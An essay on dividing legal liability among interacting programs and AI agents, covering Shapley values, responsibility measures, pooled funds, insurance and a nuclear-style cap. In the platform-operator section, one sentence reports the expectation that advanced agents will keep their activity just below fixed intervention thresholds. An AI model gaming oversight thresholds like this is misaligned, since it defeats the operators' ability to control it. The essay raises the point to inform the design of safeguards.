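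Suppose two programs are harmless alone but together cause a loss of 100. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each program comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each is responsible for the average, 50. The calculation ignores how careful the firms were, so a firm that spent a year on testing would bear the same 50 as one that did no testing.

The shares can also be unequal. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, give the example of three firms that poison a fish pond. The fish die if the chemicals exceed 75 units. Firm 1 releases 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 release 30 each. There are six orders in which the firms could join:

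- In four of them, firm 1 takes the total past 75, so its share is 4/6, or two-thirds.
- Firm 2 does so only if it joins second, straight after firm 1. That happens in one order, so its share is one-sixth.
- Firm 3's position is the same as firm 2's, so its share is also one-sixth.

Under the but-for test, only firm 1 would be at fault, because the fish would still have died without firm 2 or without firm 3. Dividing the loss by quantity would make firm 1 responsible for only 45% of it.

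The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a loss that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole loss, a party that never adds any harm pays nothing, parties with the same effect pay the same, and each party's total is the same whether a court divides two separate losses together or one at a time. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) recommends the method for dividing damages among cartel members, who are jointly and severally liable to their customers.

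This method's weakness is the amount of evidence it needs. An investigator has to work out how much harm each possible group of parties would have caused without the others. Three firms form seven groups, but ten firms form 1,023. If the investigator had to replay the events 100 times for each group because the agents behave randomly, ten firms would require more than 100,000 runs. Sampling only some of the orders in which parties could be added would reduce the work but give only an estimate.

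Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure, based on how close the outcome came to depending on one person. Their *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's action decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

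In the earlier example of twenty people pushing a bus when thirteen would have been enough, seven others would have to stop before Anna's push became decisive. Her degree of responsibility is therefore 1/8. Her Shapley value is 1/20, because all twenty people played the same part. The twenty degrees of responsibility add up to 2.5, so a court could not use them as shares of a bill. When two programs cause harm only together, each has a degree of 1, because removing either would have prevented the harm.

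### The judgement the formulas leave out

Both measures describe causation, so a court must judge fault separately. The drug shortage shows how much depends on that judgement. In the version where both firms were slightly careless, the hospital was 62 boxes short after ten rounds, compared with 4 if both had been careful, so their carelessness added 58 boxes. The hospital's carelessness alone would have added about 12, and the supplier's alone about 11. The Shapley value assigns about 30 of the 58 boxes to the hospital and 28 to the supplier.

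Now suppose the court decides that the hospital's program was reasonable. With a careful supplier, the hospital would have been 16 boxes short, so the supplier's carelessness added the other 46. The programs and the formula are the same, but the hospital's share has fallen from about half to nothing. Ferey and Dehez's method depends on this kind of decision because it compares what happened with what would have happened if some of the parties "had not acted tortiously" (wrongfully).

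A court can also adjust the shares for blame. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez show that a weighted version of the formula matches the two steps in the American Law Institute's Restatement, which divides a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. If two programs cause harm only in combination, and the court considers one firm three times as blameworthy as the other, the firms bear 75% and 25% of the loss. The court must set that ratio itself, because the formula takes it as an input.

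Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person believed or should have believed. Suppose the hospital should have thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that its supplier rationed sharply enough to cause a runaway shortage. If the hospital's program would have been decisive in that case and irrelevant otherwise, the hospital's degree of blame is 1/10. This is closer to negligence because it accounts for foresight. It still leaves out intentions and what the hospital could have done instead, and somebody has to decide what probability the hospital should have estimated.

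Causal formulas are more useful once the law has decided that people must pay without fault. Deffains describes such a rule in French law in a preface to Ferey and Dehez's paper. If some of the liable parties were at fault, they share the loss according to the seriousness of the fault and their causal role. If none was at fault, only their causal role counts, and if the court cannot determine that, they pay equal shares.

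### Making one party answer for the others

If nobody was careless and no product was defective, a court usually has nothing to divide. Several proposals would change who is liable.

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed treating some linked providers as a "commercial and technological unit". The group's example was a smart alarm that fails to alert the police to a burglary. One company made the alarm, another made the home system it connected to, and a third ran the software platform, all under contracts with each other. If the homeowner could show that the fault lay somewhere among them, all three would be jointly and severally liable. The internet provider would normally stay outside the unit, because the system would work with any provider. Courts would consider whether the companies marketed their products together, how much the products depended on each other,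 and whether they were made specifically for each other.

Companies in a unit would have good reason to test their products together and agree in advance who pays. They could not escape liability by splitting one system into many small parts. But the homeowner must still show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that makes somebody liable, so the proposal helps when the culprit is unknown but not when there is none. It also leaves out strangers whose agents meet on an open network, and some companies might not work closely together, to avoid forming a unit.

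*The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) criticises the experts' wider approach for making claims easier to prove instead of changing who has to pay. For example, access to logs does little to help people whose claims are worth less than it costs to read those logs.

A legislature could instead presume that the developer of the agent that coordinates the others bears primary responsibility. Srinivasan suggests this as one of three options, alongside joint and several liability and division by fault. The developer could rebut the presumption, so it would have reason to choose its partners carefully and keep good records. The injured person would also know whom to sue. However, a developer might have to pay for harm caused by another company's agent that it had no way to inspect, and the companies behind the other agents would have less reason to be careful.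 The presumption also would not help with flash crashes or pricing spirals, which have no coordinator.

### Should the platform operator pay?

Those harms usually happen on a platform whose operator is often the party best able to limit a feedback loop, for example by pausing trading, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did in 2010. An operator that had to pay for the whole loss would have a strong reason to install such limits. Liability could also correct the incentives of a marketplace that earns more commission when its sellers' programs keep prices high.

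Exchanges at present often owe little. On 18 May 2012, when Facebook's shares were first sold to the public, Nasdaq's program calculated an opening price, then started again if anyone had cancelled an order in the meantime. Traders kept cancelling orders before the program could finish, so it looped, and more than 30,000 orders were stuck for over two hours. Nasdaq's rules normally capped its liability at $3 million a month. With the regulator's approval, it offered its members up to $62 million, but one bank, UBS, had lost about $350 million.

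An operator that has to pay for every loss may become too cautious. It might exclude small companies' agents because it knows little about them, or slow trades that do no harm. The limits it sets on agents' activity may also fail against agents that learn. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, and recommend hiding the exact conditions that trigger an intervention. They also warn that a powerful interest could take control of a central operator. On the open internet, there may be no operator to hold liable.

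### Holding the whole group responsible

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2016 that a network of people and programs can do harm through actions that are each morally neutral. Drawing partly on strict liability, he proposed that every member whose action contributed to the harm should by default bear full moral responsibility for it, regardless of intent. Each member would then have a reason to watch the whole network and press the others to fix it.

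As a legal rule, this could make each of the fifty hospitals owe the patient the full loss, even those that had done everything possible to avoid a shortage. If good behaviour made no difference to what a hospital owed, it could be sure of protecting itself only by leaving the network. But Floridi's proposal concerns moral responsibility, and a legislature could accept that everyone should help to repair a network without making each member pay for the full loss.

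Tomašev and colleagues compare a collective of agents to a company. The law can hold a company liable without tracing a decision to one employee, and they suggest creating similar structures for agents. The injured person would need to identify only the collective. If its members had paid into a common fund, they would also have a reason to supervise each other.

Unlike a company, which has registered directors and usually some assets, a collective of agents might exist for three seconds and own nothing. If the law made the collective liable instead of the owners, they could put their riskiest agents into one with no money. Beckers and Teubner, in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, think the comparison with a company fails entirely for programs that meet by chance, as in a flash crash. They would hold the members of an organised network of people and machines liable according to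 their control and economic benefit. But they describe interacting trading programs as a "swarm", with no organisation that a court could hold liable.

### Pooled funds

For swarms, Beckers and Teubner propose a fund run by a public authority. In financial markets, the companies that make and use trading programs would pay a small fee for market access, based on their market share. Victims could claim from the fund without identifying the program responsible. The authority could also order firms able to fix the problem to carry out a "digital clean-up", for example by slowing down their programs. The proposal is based on the US Superfund, which cleans up polluted land.

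The fund would pay only victims who could show that the programs had broken a law or rule of conduct, though they would not have to show which program broke it. This requirement excludes ordinary trading losses, but it may also exclude harms that come purely from the programs' interaction. In the 2010 flash crash, for example, the fastest traders seem to have traded much as usual, and it is unclear what rule they broke together.

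A fee based on market share also does little to make firms careful. Suppose a firm with 5% of the market could spend $100,000 on a safer program and so reduce the fund's expected payments by $1 million. Society would gain $900,000, but the firm's own fees would fall by only $50,000, so it would lose $50,000. Charging riskier firms more would help, but the authority would then need to know how much each program adds to the risk. The clean-up orders are therefore important to the proposal, because they do not rely on the fee to change behaviour.

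Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, also favour a fund, because they think existing law cannot assign responsibility for some harms from AI. One precedent is the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s, as Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. But vaccine injuries are fairly predictable, and there is little data for setting fees or payments for harm by AI agents. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid paying for the others.

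Haykel suggests starting with small trials, such as a fund for unauthorised payments by financial agents. Another model is the US oil spill fund, which can pay victims immediately and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Such a fund would suit cases in which fault takes years to establish. When nobody was at fault, the fund would have to bear the cost itself.

### Why insurers fear losses that arrive together

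An insurer can cover many accidents cheaply if they happen independently. Suppose it has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in any given year. It expects to pay about $100 million a year, and in almost every year it will pay between $70 million and $130 million. If all the clients rely on the same AI system and fail together, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion at once, and otherwise pays nothing.

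Insurers had begun to limit this danger before AI agents became common. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Many cyber policies also cover an outage only after it has lasted several hours, or set a low limit on payments for failures at a supplier. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover no more than 10–20% of that loss.

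In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions then. Berkley's especially broad wording ruled out claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

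Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by using optional clauses from Verisk, which writes standard wording for US policies. These clauses might not affect a hospital whose ordering program follows a fixed rule, but the hospital could be uninsured if a language-model agent placed the orders. An injured patient would be worse off too, because a right to collect the full loss from any liable firm is of little use if none of the firms can pay.

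Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Neither program in the drug shortage performed worse than expected, so this kind of policy might not cover an interaction harm at all. Tomašev and colleagues would make insurance a condition of entering an agent market, with premiums that rise with the risk. An insurer could then refuse to cover agents without basic safeguards, but it would still have to set a premium for each agent when the risk depends partly on which other agents are in the market.

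### Could AI copy nuclear power?

The US government faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as it now stands, requires each large nuclear plant to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further loss.

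In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a version for the most advanced AI models. Only their developers would be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance. Supporters of this approach argue that a cap makes the risk insurable and that insurers would then insist on safer practices. A shared pool also gives each company a reason to worry about its competitors' safety, since it must help pay for their accidents.

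A limit also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the largest losses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for nearly the opposite approach. He would let courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay in advance for risks they could never cover afterwards. Haykel describes possible compromises. The law could cap the liability of a developer that passes outside audits, or it could give the developer immunity from suits by its own customers, who chose to use the product, but not from suits by bystanders.

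The nuclear model has a more basic difficulty with interaction harms, because a harm between two companies' agents has no site comparable to a reactor. The United States has fewer than a hundred large commercial reactors, all licensed, and an accident happens at a particular one, so everybody knows whose insurance pays first. If two agents met on an exchange or marketplace, the law could treat that platform as the site and require its operator to insure it. A pool for agents that meet on the open internet would first need a register of who runs them.
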